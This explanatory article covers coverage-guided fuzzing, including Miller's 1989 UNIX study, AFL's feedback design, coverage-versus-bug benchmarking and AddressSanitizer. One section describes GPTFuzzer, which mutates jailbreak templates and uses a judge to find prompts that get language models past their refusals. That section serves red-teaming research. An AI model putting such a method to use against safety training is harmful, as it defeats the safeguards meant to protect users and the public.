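# Coverage-Guided Fuzzing and the Automated Search for Failures in Language Models

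## What a fuzzer does, and what it means to fuzz a language model

Fuzzing is a method of testing software in which a program called a fuzzer generates a great many inputs, runs another program on each one and checks for failures. Software companies use it to find security faults before attackers do, though attackers use it too. Since 2023, researchers have built similar fuzzers for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These fuzzers search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse.

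*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines fuzzing as running a program on inputs from a space that "protrudes" beyond the inputs the program expects. A damaged music file is a typical example. The inputs need not be random, though the earliest fuzzers used only random ones.

### Random input and crashing programs

*Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026), a thesis, traces fuzzing to the 1950s, when programmers working with punched cards knew from experience that random input exposed faults. The word "fuzz" came later, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Barton Miller assigned a fuzzing experiment there as a project in his graduate operating systems class in autumn 1988, according to UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*. The idea came from a storm, when one of the researchers was working from home over a telephone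 line and the rain put stray characters on the line that crashed programs.

Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, then did the same thing deliberately. (The journal version appeared in December 1990, the date most people give for the start of fuzzing.) Their program produced a stream of random characters, and a script fed the stream to a utility and checked for a core file, which UNIX writes when a program ends abnormally. They tried 88 utilities on seven versions of UNIX, though they tested only one program on one of the seven. On the other six, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung. IBM's AIX, a commercially tested product, had the lowest rate but did barely better than the rest. The popular editors vi and emacs were among the utilities that failed.

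The study set a low bar for passing. A utility that printed nonsense and then ended normally counted as a success.

A crash of this kind usually starts with a memory error. A C program sets aside a fixed-size block of memory, called a buffer, for the text it is about to read. One utility in the study, tsort, reserved room for 50 characters at a time and then read in strings of any length. C does not stop copying at the end of the buffer, so the extra characters overwrite whatever is next to it. The program may eventually access an address that the operating system never gave it, and the operating system then kills it with a fatal signal, most often a "segmentation fault". Manès and colleagues divide memory errors into spatial ones, like this overflow, where the program accesses memory outside the intended object, and temporal ones, where it uses memory after freeing it.

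The missing check is also a security hole, because whoever sends the input chooses the bytes that spill over. Near the buffer there may be an address that the program will jump to when the current routine ends. Random characters replace it with a meaningless address and the program crashes, but an attacker can replace it with one that makes the program run the attacker's instructions. The Internet worm of 1988 got in partly through gets(), a C routine that reads a line of text without limiting its length, and Miller and colleagues crashed the ftp and telnet utilities through the same routine. A crash alone doesn't establish that an attack is possible, but the programmer now has an exact input that triggers the bug, and someone can use it to work out what an attacker could do.

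These mistakes have persisted. Miller, Koski and colleagues (1995), in *Fuzz Revisited*, repeated the study five years later and still crashed many utilities. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, ran the original tools on current Linux utilities and crashed dash, a command shell. Dash treats each byte as a signed number, so some bytes come out negative, and one path through its code uses those negative numbers as positions in a table. The 1989 report describes the same mistake in eqn, a program for typesetting equations.

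### The loop and its two signals

Purely random input seldom gets far into a program. In an example from Manès and colleagues, a branch runs only if a 32-bit input equals 42, so a random guess reaches it about once in 4.3 billion tries. A music player given random bytes will reject nearly all of them before it reaches the code that decodes sound. Fuzzers therefore usually start from a valid file and change a small part of it. The changed file is still mostly valid, so the program accepts it, but it contains an odd value.

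In *american fuzzy lop*, the manual for his fuzzer AFL, Zalewski describes an algorithm built on this idea. AFL's copyright notice begins in 2013, and the tool became the baseline for much of the research that followed. AFL's loop has four main steps.

1. Pick a seed, which is an input from a pool that the fuzzer maintains. The user supplies the first ones, ideally small and valid files.
2. Mutate the seed. AFL flips bits, adds or subtracts small numbers, inserts and deletes blocks of bytes, and sometimes joins two seeds together.
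3. Run the target program on the result.
4. Decide whether to keep the new input as a seed, and whether to report it as a failure.

In the last step, the fuzzer decides whether to keep the input and whether to report a failure. It bases the first decision on feedback, which is information from the run that helps it choose where to search next. AFL's feedback is coverage, a record of which parts of the program the run executed. AFL keeps an input if the run made a jump between blocks of code that no earlier run had made, or made a known jump a markedly different number of times. The fuzzer bases the second decision on an oracle, the test that recognises a failure. AFL's oracle checks whether a fatal signal ended the program, and uses a time limit to catch hangs.

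Suppose AFL is testing an image library. It changes one byte in the header of a valid picture, and the library takes a branch for some rare colour format and finishes normally. The oracle detects no failure, but the feedback marks the input as new, so AFL keeps it. A later mutation of that file changes its stated width, the code for the rare format copies too much data, and the library crashes. A fuzzer without feedback would have discarded the first file and needed to make both changes at once to find the crash.

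AFL's output directory shows the separation between feedback and oracle. AFL saves inputs that did something new in a folder called queue and inputs that crashed the program in one called crashes. It also links each crash to its parent in the queue, an input that did not crash. Miller's experiment had an oracle but no feedback, so the results of earlier random strings did not influence later ones.

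Fuzzers used coverage before AFL. In a recollection in AFL++'s *Historical Notes*, Zalewski mainly credits Tavis Ormandy, who in 2007 used coverage measurements to select good starting files from a large collection and then fuzzed those files in the ordinary way. AFL instead measures coverage throughout the search, so its pool of seeds keeps growing as it runs.

Manès and colleagues define an oracle as a program that determines whether a run violates a given security policy. The policy can be anything an observer could check from the run, not only whether it crashed, as long as somebody can write the rule as code. For example, Zalewski suggests adding a few lines to the target so that it aborts when two arithmetic libraries disagree on the same sum.

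### How much the fuzzer sees

Fuzzers differ in how much of the target they observe. A black-box fuzzer, such as Miller's, observes only inputs and outputs. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's internals. The most common kind treats the input as an unknown, collects the conditions that lead down each path, and uses a solver to find an input that satisfies them. Grey-box fuzzers such as AFL fall between the two. A special compiler inserts recording code into the target, and the fuzzer reads the record after each run without analysing the program's logic.

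The main argument for grey-box testing is speed. In the *Historical Notes*, Zalewski argues that instrumentation isn't worthwhile if it makes finding a bug ten times more likely but slows the program a hundredfold. He designed AFL to run most targets at close to their normal speed.

Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (December 2016) offered continuous fuzzing to widely used open-source projects. It reported that the service had found 150 bugs so far and was running about four trillion test cases a week. In one early case, the service found a buffer overflow in FreeType, a library that draws text on more than a billion devices, within hours of the source code change that introduced it. The maintainer fixed the bug and the service confirmed the fix, all in one day. Serebryany's conference talk *OSS-Fuzz* cites Heartbleed as one reason for starting the service. Heartbleed was a memory error in the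 OpenSSL encryption library that let strangers read fragments of a server's memory.

AFL went without maintenance for a time, and *AFL++* describes the successor that Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues built from its code. Google archived Zalewski's original repository in March 2024.

Blind testing is still useful alongside coverage-guided fuzzing. Shafique and colleagues ran both methods on ten Linux utilities, each in its standard version and in a version that an AI system had written from the documentation. Random testing found seven crashes and AFL++ found ten, with no crash in common. Part of the difference in results comes from the setup. Three of the seven crashes were in less, a text viewer that AFL++ could not test because it needs a terminal. The random tests also varied command-line options and input data together, while the AFL++ runs varied one and held the other fixed. Even so,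 coverage helps a search without guaranteeing that it will reach everything a blind search would.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and judges

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a sequence of words, it computes which word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. Developers first fit its parameters, often billions of numbers, to an enormous collection of writing. Many then train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare the model's answers and training shifts the parameters towards the kind of answer they preferred. If the raters prefer a polite refusal over instructions for a crime, the model learns to refuse such requests.

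A refusal is therefore an output like any other. Developers can place separate filters around a model, but no line of code inside the model tests whether a request is forbidden, so there is no missing check to find, as there was in tsort. Training makes the model very likely to refuse requests similar to those it covered, and a jailbreak is a wording for which refusal is not likely enough.

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) applied the fuzzing loop to this problem in *GPTFUZZER*, citing AFL as their inspiration. They call the forbidden request the question. A template is a reusable text, typically a description of a scenario, with a gap into which any question fits. Inserting a question into a template produces a jailbreak prompt. At the time, people wrote templates by hand and shared them online, and developers retrained their models against them. Yu and colleagues took a template that worked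 on an older version of ChatGPT but failed on an updated one, and found that adding some text at its start made it work on both. This suggested that a program could make failed templates work again through small changes.

GPTFuzzer starts with a pool of human-written templates. On each pass it picks a template, rewrites it, inserts the question and sends the prompt to the model, which uses one query. It is a black-box fuzzer, so it works without access to the model's parameters.

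The fuzzer then has to decide what happened, which strains the comparison with AFL. A model that gives dangerous instructions doesn't crash; it returns fluent text and ends normally, which is a pass by Miller's standard. A judge, which can be a rule, a classifier or another language model, therefore has to read the answer and label it a success or a failure for the attack. Yu and colleagues report that their fuzzer succeeded, according to its judge, more than 90% of the time against ChatGPT and Llama-2, both models of 2023.

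GPTFuzzer also uses the judge to decide which templates to keep, and keeps a template only if the judge calls the answer a success. Yu and colleagues describe ordinary fuzzers as returning an input to the pool if it crashes the program or reaches new code, but their own loop has no equivalent of the second condition. GPTFuzzer therefore discards a template that brought the model closer to answering without succeeding, whereas AFL would have kept the equivalent input and built on it.

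Whether this is still fuzzing depends on how one reads the definition. Any text is a well-formed prompt, so nothing a jailbreak fuzzer sends is malformed in the way a broken music file is. But its prompts go beyond what the developer prepared the model for, and an observer can check the answers, which is enough to meet Manès and colleagues' definition. The policy is the weak point, because no one has managed to write "Do not give harmful answers" as a few lines of code.

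| Step | AFL | Jailbreak fuzzer (GPTFuzzer) |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a seed | A file from a pool in which each new entry did something new in the program | A template from a pool that starts with human-written ones |
| Mutate it | Flip bits, change numbers, insert, delete or join blocks of bytes | Rewrite the wording of the template |
| Run the target | Execute the program and record its coverage | Insert the question, send one query, read the answer |
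| Decide: keep? | Yes, if the run shows new coverage | Yes, if the judge calls the answer a success |
| Decide: report? | Yes, if a fatal signal or the time limit ended the run | Yes, on the same verdict from the judge |

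## Coverage feedback in AFL: how keeping small novelties makes rare inputs reachable

To keep inputs that do something new, AFL needs a low-overhead record of what each run did and a rule for what counts as new. Zalewski explained both in *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz*, a design document that the AFL++ project still publishes with a warning that it is rather outdated. He called the tool a collection of hacks that had worked in practice and claimed no theory behind it.

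### Recording jumps in a 64 kB table

A compiled program consists of blocks, which are stretches of instructions that run straight through from first to last, and jumps between them. AFL's compiler adds a small piece of code at each branch point. With simpler names than Zalewski's, it amounts to these three lines:

```
current = THIS_BLOCKS_RANDOM_NUMBER;
counters[current ^ previous]++;
previous = current >> 1;
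```

The compiler gives each block a random number when it builds the program, and `current` holds the number of the block that has just started. The second line combines this number with a value left over from the previous block using exclusive-or (`^`), which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The result is a position in the table `counters`, and the program adds one to the counter there. The table holds 65,536 one-byte counters, or 64 kB. The target and the fuzzer share this memory, so the fuzzer can read the counters when the run ends.

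The third line shifts the current block's number one bit to the right, which halves it, and saves the result for use at the next block. The shift lets the table record the direction of a jump. Suppose block A has the number 12 (1100 in binary) and block B has the number 10 (1010). Without the shift, exclusive-or gives 6 in either order, so a jump from A to B and a jump from B to A would use the same counter. With the shift, A to B gives 10 ^ 6 = 12, and B to A gives 12 ^ 5 = 9. The shift also distinguishes between blocks that jump back to themselves, which would otherwise all give 0.

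AFL records jumps between blocks because a simpler record of which blocks ran would miss differences in their order. For example, a run through A, B, C, D, E and a run through A, B, D, C, E execute the same five blocks, but only the second jumps from B to D. This difference matters, according to Zalewski, because security holes more often come from the program moving between states in an unexpected order than from reaching a new block.

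Two jumps sometimes share a counter. By Zalewski's figures, this affects about 1.5% of jumps in a program with 2,000 branches, 7% with 10,000 and 30% with 50,000. He accepted this because a table of this size fits in the processor's fast cache and the fuzzer can scan it in microseconds. The limit has become more of a problem as programs have grown. According to AFL++'s *Changelog*, version 4.20c raised the number of jumps the tool can handle from 6 million to 4 billion.

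### Which inputs AFL keeps

AFL also keeps a global table of the jumps made in earlier runs. After each run, it compares the new record with this table and saves the input if the run made a new jump.

The rule ignores the overall order of a run. If AFL has already recorded the runs A, B, C, D, E and A, B, C, A, E, then a run that loops through A, B, C three times and then continues to D and E makes no new jump, though its path is quite different from the other two. AFL ignores order deliberately, because a program with loops has an enormous number of possible paths. If it treated every new path as a discovery, it would save nearly everything and the pool would be useless as a guide.

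Counting how often each jump occurs recovers some of the lost information. AFL sorts the counts into eight buckets: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127 and 128 or more. It saves an input if any jump's count falls into a bucket that is new for that jump. AFL therefore saves an input that makes a block run twice when it had always run once, but not one that only takes a loop from 47 rounds to 48. It would also keep the run with three loops in the example above, since the jump from A to B occurs three times.

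The buckets help AFL find overflows like the one in tsort, which has room for 50 characters. If a program copied a string into such a space one character at a time, strings of about 8, 16 and 32 characters would each put the copying loop in a new bucket, so AFL would save them in turn. A string of 32 characters needs to grow much less to pass 50 than a string of three does.

A one-byte counter goes back to 0 after 255, so a jump that occurs exactly 256 times appears not to have happened. Zalewski considered this rare enough to ignore. Fioraldi and colleagues tried two fixes in AFL++. Freezing the counter at 255 made the fuzzer perform worse overall. The other fix, NeverZero, adds one more whenever the counter overflows, so the count for a jump that occurred is never 0. It improved both coverage and speed, and they made it the default for most kinds of instrumentation.

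Saved inputs join the pool (AFL calls it the queue) without replacing older ones. Some earlier fuzzers kept a single best input and tried to increase its coverage, but Zalewski found that this gave no substantial benefit over blind fuzzing in his tests. File formats usually have features that exclude each other, such as greyscale and colour in a picture, and a fuzzer that keeps only the better of the two will stop exploring the other. With most targets, AFL's queue grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 files. Only 10 to 30% of them are saved for new jumps, and the rest for new hit counts.

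### Choosing a seed and running it quickly

A queue of several thousand files contains a lot of duplication, because a later file often triggers all the jumps its ancestors did and a few more. AFL therefore marks some entries as favoured. It gives every entry a score that rises with running time and file size, and finds the lowest-scoring entry for each jump. Then it goes through the jumps one at a time, and if the favoured set doesn't yet cover a jump, it adds the lowest-scoring entry for that jump. The resulting set is usually five to ten times smaller than the queue and still covers every known jump.

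AFL keeps the other entries but usually skips them. While any favoured entries remain unfuzzed, it skips 99% of the rest. Once there are none, it skips 95% of the non-favoured entries it has fuzzed before and 75% of those it hasn't.

AFL also shortens each new entry by cutting out blocks of data, keeping each cut only if the record of the run stays the same. This shortens files by 5 to 20% on average. A shorter file runs faster, and a random change to it is more likely to hit something important in the format rather than bulk data.

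Once AFL has picked a seed, it mutates it mostly blindly, without working out which byte affects which branch. The method therefore depends on running a very large number of inputs, and much of AFL's engineering goes into making each run fast. Starting a program normally means loading it, linking its libraries and initialising them. AFL's fork server does this once, stops the program at the first instrumented function, and clones the stopped process for each new input. This makes fuzzing 1.5 to 2 times faster with fast targets. If the user moves the stopping point past a slow start-up routine, the speedup can exceed ten times with some programs. In persistent mode, one process handles many inputs in a loop, which can speed up fast targets by a factor of five or more but usually requires changes to the target's code.

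AFL gives up some coverage for speed too. By default, it rejects any input that takes more than five times the normal running time it measured at the start. If an input improved coverage by 1% but took 100 times as long, Zalewski preferred to discard it and hope to find a faster one that reaches the same code.

The AFL++ maintainers have changed much of this part of the design. According to the changelog for version 4.21c, they used two processor-core years of queue data to develop a new method of choosing from the queue. They say it gave a noticeable improvement in coverage "although the results seem counterintuitive". Version 4.31c turned off splicing, the joining of two seeds, because research had found it counterproductive. The fuzzer now turns it on automatically only when two passes through the queue have produced nothing.

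### Finding "bad!" one letter at a time

A small example shows how much saving inputs helps. A program reads four bytes and compares them one at a time with `b`, `a`, `d` and `!`. It exits normally at the first mismatch and crashes if all four match.

A blind fuzzer that fills the four bytes at random has one chance in 256^4, or 2^32, of producing "bad!" on each run, so it needs about 4.3 billion runs on average.

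Now suppose the fuzzer records coverage and starts from a seed with none of the letters in the right place. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each mutation picks one of the four bytes at random and gives it a random value. (AFL's real mutations are more varied.) A mutation has a 1 in 4 chance of picking the first byte and a 1 in 256 chance of changing it to `b`, so the first step has a chance of 1 in 1,024. When it happens, the program reaches the second check for the first time, and the fuzzer saves the input. Each of the next three steps, setting the `a`, the `d` and the `!`, has the same chance. If the fuzzer always mutates its best seed, the four steps take about 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 runs on average.

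A real fuzzer cannot identify the best seed in advance. If it picks evenly among its saved seeds, only some of its runs start from the best one, and each step takes longer than the last.

| Step | Seeds in the pool | Runs, always using the best seed | Runs, picking evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find `b` | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Find `a` | 2 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Find `d` | 3 | 1,024 | 3,072 |
| Find `!` | 4 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
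| Total | | 4,096 | 10,240 |

At 1,000 runs a second, the blind search would take about 50 days and the slower of the two guided searches about ten seconds. The gain comes entirely from saving partial successes, not from clever mutations. Because the fuzzer has to get only one byte right at a time, the numbers of runs needed for each byte add up instead of multiplying.

Culling does not reduce the waste from picking seeds evenly. Each seed in the pool stays favoured because it fails at a different check and so makes one jump that no other seed makes. AFLFast, an extension of AFL that Fioraldi and colleagues built into AFL++, reduces this waste by giving more runs to seeds whose paths few other inputs have taken. Here most mutated inputs fail at the first or second check, so the seed that has got furthest would receive more of the runs, and the total would fall from 10,240 towards 4,096.

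The example depends on the checks being nested. *Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, a set of course notes, has a version in which they are independent: the program adds one to a count for each correct letter and crashes if the count passes 3. Coverage helps much less there. Once the fuzzer has saved one input with `b` in place and another with `a` in place, an input with both makes no new jump, so the fuzzer discards it. With the single-byte mutations above, it reaches the crash only if each new letter appears in the seed that already has all the earlier ones. If the fuzzer picks seeds evenly, the chance of that is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4, or 1 in 24. Otherwise, the letters are spread across different seeds, and the fuzzer needs several correct changes at once to combine them.

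### When the program compares all four bytes at once

The advantage disappears if the program checks the four bytes in a single step, for example by comparing them as one 32-bit number. "bad?" and "zzzz" then fail the same comparison and make the same jump, so the fuzzer doesn't save "bad?" and has no partial match to mutate further. Changing one byte of the original seed can never produce the crash, and replacing all four bytes at random has one chance in 2^32 of succeeding. The fuzzer also takes longer than a blind one, because it spends time recording coverage that never changes.

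Comparisons like this are common because many file formats start with a fixed marker of several bytes and many programs look for keywords. Fuzzer developers have found several ways to get past them.

AFL accepts a dictionary of words that the user expects the program to look for, and inserts each word whole into the input. It can also detect some of these words on its own. If flipping any byte in a short run of bytes changes the program's path in the same way, the program is probably comparing the whole run with a fixed value, and AFL adds the run to its dictionary. But this method finds only words that a seed already contains.

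LAF-Intel, which AFL++ includes, changes the program instead. During compilation, it replaces each 32-bit comparison with a chain of four one-byte comparisons. It also splits text comparisons into one-byte comparisons when one side is known in advance. Our program then has four nested checks again, so the estimate of about 10,240 runs applies once more.

RedQueen relies on programs often comparing bytes copied directly from the input. If the input contains "zqkx" and the fuzzer sees the program compare "zqkx" with "bad!", it can find "zqkx" in the input, replace it with "bad!" and pass the check almost immediately. The search would be ambiguous if the same bytes occurred in many places, so RedQueen first replaces as much of the input as it can with random data without changing the coverage. It can also handle checksums, which are numbers that a program computes from a file to detect damage.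 It removes the check from the program while it searches, then tries to repair the checksum in any interesting file it finds. AFL++ has its own version, in which an instrumentation pass called CmpLog writes both sides of each comparison to a 256 MB shared table.

RedQueen's method works only when the compared value is recognisable in the input, so it fails if the program scrambles the bytes before comparing them. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) lists fuzzers such as Driller and MAYHEM, which occasionally use a solver for a difficult check, the white-box method from the previous section, and T-Fuzz, which removes checks from the program. All these techniques take extra running time. When Fioraldi and colleagues compared the techniques in AFL++, each one helped on some programs and made the fuzzer worse on others.

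### AFL's test on GNU patch

Zalewski tested how much each part of the feedback contributes on GNU patch, a program that reads a list of changes and applies them to a file. He gave the fuzzer a dummy text file that contained no such list and let it make one pass through its queue. He also ran a blind version twice, once for a single round and once for about as many executions of patch as the guided versions had.

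| Guidance | Blocks reached | Jumps reached | Best file the fuzzer produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting file only | 156 | 163 | none |
| Blind, one round | 182 | 205 | First 2 bytes of a list of changes |
| Blind, longer run | 228 | 265 | First 4 bytes of a list of changes |
| Blocks | 855 | 1,130 | An almost valid list |
| Jumps | 1,452 | 2,070 | A list with one change |
| Jumps and hit counts (AFL) | 1,765 | 2,597 | A list with four changes |

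In the last column, the blind fuzzer got as far as the opening characters of the format, while AFL, without any description of the format, built a list with four separate sections. AFL reached nearly eight times as many blocks as the longer blind run. Most of the improvement came from having feedback at all. Switching from blocks to jumps added another 70%, and hit counts added about 22% to that.

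In a second experiment he gave the fuzzer a valid list of changes to start with and allowed only simple step-by-step mutations such as bit flips. The differences between methods shrank. Blind fuzzing reached 1,101 blocks, block guidance 1,255, jump guidance 1,259 and AFL's full method 1,452. So a good starting file partly replaces feedback. The full method found one crash, and the others found none.

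These numbers are tentative because they come from the tool's author, they concern one program, and he doesn't report repeating the runs. Klees and colleagues show how badly a single run can mislead. They tested AFL against AFLFast on nm, a utility that lists the names in a compiled program. In one run of each, AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and AFLFast found about 800, but the medians of 30 runs were 400 for AFL and close to 1,250 for AFLFast. The gap between blind and guided fuzzing on GNU patch is probably too large to be luck, but the 22% for hit counts is less certain.

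The tests also measure coverage, which the guided versions select for, so we should expect those versions to score higher. Users want to find bugs, and the only evidence about bugs in these tests is a single crash.

### Does more coverage mean more bugs?

A fuzzer can't find a bug in code that it never runs, so coverage and bugs must be connected. The strength of that connection matters in practice because bugs are rare and researchers often compare fuzzers by coverage alone. Klees and colleagues surveyed 32 fuzzing papers and found that 14 measured coverage. They argue that there is no fundamental reason that maximising coverage should lead directly to bugs, and that the correlation may be weak, so a large gain in coverage could bring almost no gain in bugs. They recommend counting actual bugs and using coverage as a secondary measure.

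Their argument on this point rested on reasoning and earlier studies of test suites. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, measured the connection directly for fuzzers. They ran ten fuzzers on each of 24 widely used C programs, 20 times for 23 hours each, which took about 13 years of processor time. The fuzzers produced 341,595 bug reports, which automatic sorting and two software engineers reduced to 235 distinct bugs.

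The study has two results, depending on how the question is framed. The first is a correlation: as a fuzzer covers more of a program, the total number of bugs it has found tends to rise too. The average correlation, where 1 means the two totals rise together perfectly, was 0.91 across the 17 programs in which the fuzzers found bugs. Some of this correlation was inevitable, because neither total can fall while a fuzzer is running.

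The second question is whether ranking the fuzzers by coverage gives the same order as ranking them by bugs. Often it doesn't. The two rankings agreed at only about 0.5 on the same scale. Even when Böhme and colleagues looked only at pairs of fuzzers with a statistically significant difference on both measures, the better fuzzer by coverage was typically the worse one by bugs on 10 to 20% of the programs. Agreement became strong when they compared branch coverage with bug counts and required an extremely strict significance level on both, but only 11 of the 45 pairs met that requirement.

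*In Bugs We Trust?* (July 2026), by Madadi, Lee, Böhme and colleagues, gives part of the explanation. They suspected that the bug counts were unreliable. They took most of the 2022 data, split the test programs at random into two halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half and checked whether the rankings matched. They repeated this for up to 10,000 splits, then did the same with their own new experiments on Magma, a collection of programs into which its developers had reinserted known bugs.

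| Ranking on one half | Ranking on the other half | Agreement, 2022 data | Agreement, Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs | Bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage | Bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Bug counts on one half of the 2022 programs poorly predicted bug counts on the other half. A fuzzer that came first on one half often came fourth to sixth on the other, since a fuzzer could do well on one program and badly on another. Coverage predicted the bug ranking better than a second bug count did. On Magma, a benchmark designed for comparing fuzzers by the bugs they find, coverage and bug counts predicted the ranking equally well. Noise in the bug counts therefore explains much of the disagreement that Böhme and colleagues reported in 2022, so that disagreement is weaker evidence against coverage than it first appeared.

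These two studies still provide little evidence on whether following coverage is the best way to search. All the fuzzers in the 2022 data that Madadi and colleagues reused rely on coverage feedback, and most are variants of AFL. The programs came from OSS-Fuzz, where some of the same fuzzers had found many of the known bugs. The results support using coverage to compare fuzzers in this family, which is a narrower claim than people often make for coverage.

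### Reaching a line and triggering its fault

Coverage has a more basic limit that better statistics won't remove. It records that a line ran but little about the values it ran with, and most bugs need particular values. Böhme and colleagues offer this as a reason for the mismatch between coverage and bugs found. A program may have to execute a certain sequence of statements, or be in a certain state, before a fault does any damage. Sanitizers are extra checks, compiled into the program, that stop it at a hidden memory error. They make the damage visible when it occurs but don't produce the values that trigger the bug. Magma has a small check beside each bug that records separately whether a fuzzer reached the faulty code and whether it met the condition that triggers the fault.

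A serious example came to light in September 2023 in libwebp, Google's library for WebP images, which browsers and many other programs use. Attackers were exploiting the flaw before the fix came out. OSS-Fuzz had been testing the library but missed it. The lossless form of WebP stores pixels in Huffman codes, which give common values short codes and rare values long ones. The decoder builds lookup tables from code lengths in the file, and it reserved enough memory for the largest tables that valid codes could require. But it wrote the tables before it had finished checking that the codes were valid, so a file with carefully chosen invalid lengths could make the tables larger than the reserved memory.

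Any ordinary lossless image runs the code that builds these tables, so reaching it is easy. To overflow the memory, a file needs tables near their maximum size and then an invalid one that pushes the total over the limit. A file that gets halfway there makes much the same jumps as a harmless image, so the fuzzer is unlikely to save it. The four-byte comparison poses the same problem, but here no comparison in the program contains the needed values, so RedQueen and LAF-Intel can't help.

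The flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, is a clearer example. In 2026, Anthropic reported that one of its Claude models had found the 16-year-old flaw in the H.264 video decoder, on a line that automated tests had already run many times. H.264 divides each frame into slices, and the decoder keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The table uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". Real videos have only a few slices per frame, so nobody noticed that a frame with 65,536 of them would give a real slice this number. The decoder then mistakes an unused position for part of that slice and writes outside its memory.

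AFL's hit counts can't guide a fuzzer to a file with 65,536 slices. The highest bucket is "128 or more", so once a file has a few hundred slices, adding more earns no further credit. The fuzzer has to go from there to 65,536 without any guidance, and each added slice makes the file larger and slower to process, which counts against it when AFL picks its favoured seeds. In the tsort example the limit was 50, and the buckets guided the search most of the way.

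One possible response is to record more detail. AFL records pairs of consecutive blocks, while AFL++ can record sequences of up to 16 blocks, or which function call led to a jump. Both options save more inputs that differ only in how they reached the same code. Fioraldi and colleagues note that the function-call version seems effective but causes more collisions in the table and runs more slowly. AFL++ has also changed its mutations to address this problem. Since version 4.08c, it starts with mutations that tend to find new paths and, after ten minutes without a find, switches to mutations that tend to cause crashes.

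Böhme and colleagues still consider coverage an excellent goal for a fuzzer. Bugs are too rare to guide a search, because nearly every run finds none. Coverage changes often enough that the fuzzer can use it to choose which of two harmless inputs to build on.

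## Crashes and sanitizers: how a program reports its own failure

AFL uses coverage to guide its search, but reaching new code does not mean the program has failed. To detect failures, AFL relies on the operating system. When a process ends on a UNIX-like system, the program that started it receives a status number, which shows whether the process finished normally or was killed by a fatal signal. Signal 11 indicates a segmentation fault, and signal 6 indicates that the process aborted itself. AFL reads this number after every run.

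### Why a crash is a good oracle

The check adds almost no overhead because the processor restricts memory access even when the program isn't being fuzzed. It divides memory into pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, and the operating system sets which pages each process may use. An access to any other page interrupts the program.

The fuzzer also needs no information about the program's purpose. To check that an image library decoded a picture correctly, someone has to know what the picture should look like. But a segmentation fault means the same thing in an image library, a shell and a database. This is why Miller and colleagues could test 88 unrelated utilities with one script.

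Developers can usually replay a crash too. The fuzzer saves the input, and anyone who runs the same version of the program on it should get the same fault, even with a debugger attached. Replay may fail when the fault also depends on something besides the input, such as the timing of two threads. Antithesis, a software-testing company, describes such a bug in the SQLite database. It was a data race, in which two parts of a program use the same data at once without coordinating, and it had been there since 2010. SQLite's developers could not reproduce it in ordinary use, so they had to add code that forced the timing before they could check their fix.

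A crash is nearly always a real defect, since a correct program has no reason to access memory that it doesn't own. But a program may also crash because it exceeds a memory limit set by the fuzzer, or because it aborts on purpose when it gets bad input. Aborting on purpose is tolerable in a command-line tool but not in a server that thousands of people share. Still, a developer can normally assume that a reported segmentation fault is a bug before knowing anything else about it.

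### AddressSanitizer and silent memory errors

The main weakness of the operating system's check is that it works on whole pages. Most objects in a program are much smaller than a page, so a program can read or write past the end of one object and into the next without leaving its own pages. When tsort copied a 51st character into its space for 50, the extra character may have landed in unused padding, corrupted something that caused a crash much later, or done no visible harm. A fuzzer that checks only for signals would miss many of these errors.

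*AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) presents a tool that checks memory almost byte by byte. Its compiler module inserts a check before each memory access, and its library replaces malloc and free, the C routines for allocating and releasing memory.

The library puts a strip of memory, called a redzone, on either side of each object and marks it as "poisoned", which means the program must not touch it. Redzones between allocated objects are at least 32 bytes long. When the program frees an object, the library poisons all of it and holds it in a queue called the quarantine to delay reuse of the memory. If the program then uses the freed object by mistake, it accesses poisoned memory.

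AddressSanitizer records what is poisoned in a separate area called shadow memory, which has one byte for every eight bytes of the program's memory. Malloc normally starts objects at multiples of eight, so within any group of eight bytes the usable ones come first. One number is therefore enough to describe the group:

- 0 means that the program may use all eight bytes.
- A number k from 1 to 7 means that it may use only the first k.
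- A negative number means that it may use none of them.

Before an access of one, two or four bytes, the compiled program runs a check that amounts to this, leaving out a fixed offset:

```
k = shadow[address / 8];
if (k != 0 && address % 8 + size > k)
    report_and_crash(address);
```

Suppose tsort's buffer starts at an address that is a multiple of eight. Its 50 bytes fill six groups of eight with two bytes left over, so the shadow holds six 0s, then a 2, then negative numbers for the redzone. The 50th character goes to position 49, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8. Adding the one-byte size of the access gives 2, which doesn't exceed k = 2, so the write goes ahead. For the 51st character, at position 50, the sum is 3, which exceeds k, so the program stops at the instruction that made the mistake.

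AFL has AddressSanitizer abort the program when it detects an error. The program then ends with an ordinary fatal signal, so the fuzzer's oracle doesn't have to change.

Serebryany and colleagues found that AddressSanitizer slowed a standard set of C and C++ benchmarks by 73% on average, with the two worst programs taking about 2.6 times as long as normal. Memory use rose 3.4 times. LLVM's current documentation, *AddressSanitizer*, gives a typical slowdown of 2x, so a fuzzer using the tool gets through perhaps half as many inputs in the same time. By Zalewski's rule of thumb, which weighs slowdown against bugs found, this is worth accepting if silent errors are at all common, and they seem to be. Serebryany and colleagues counted over 300 previously unknown bugs that the tool had found in the Chromium browser alone.

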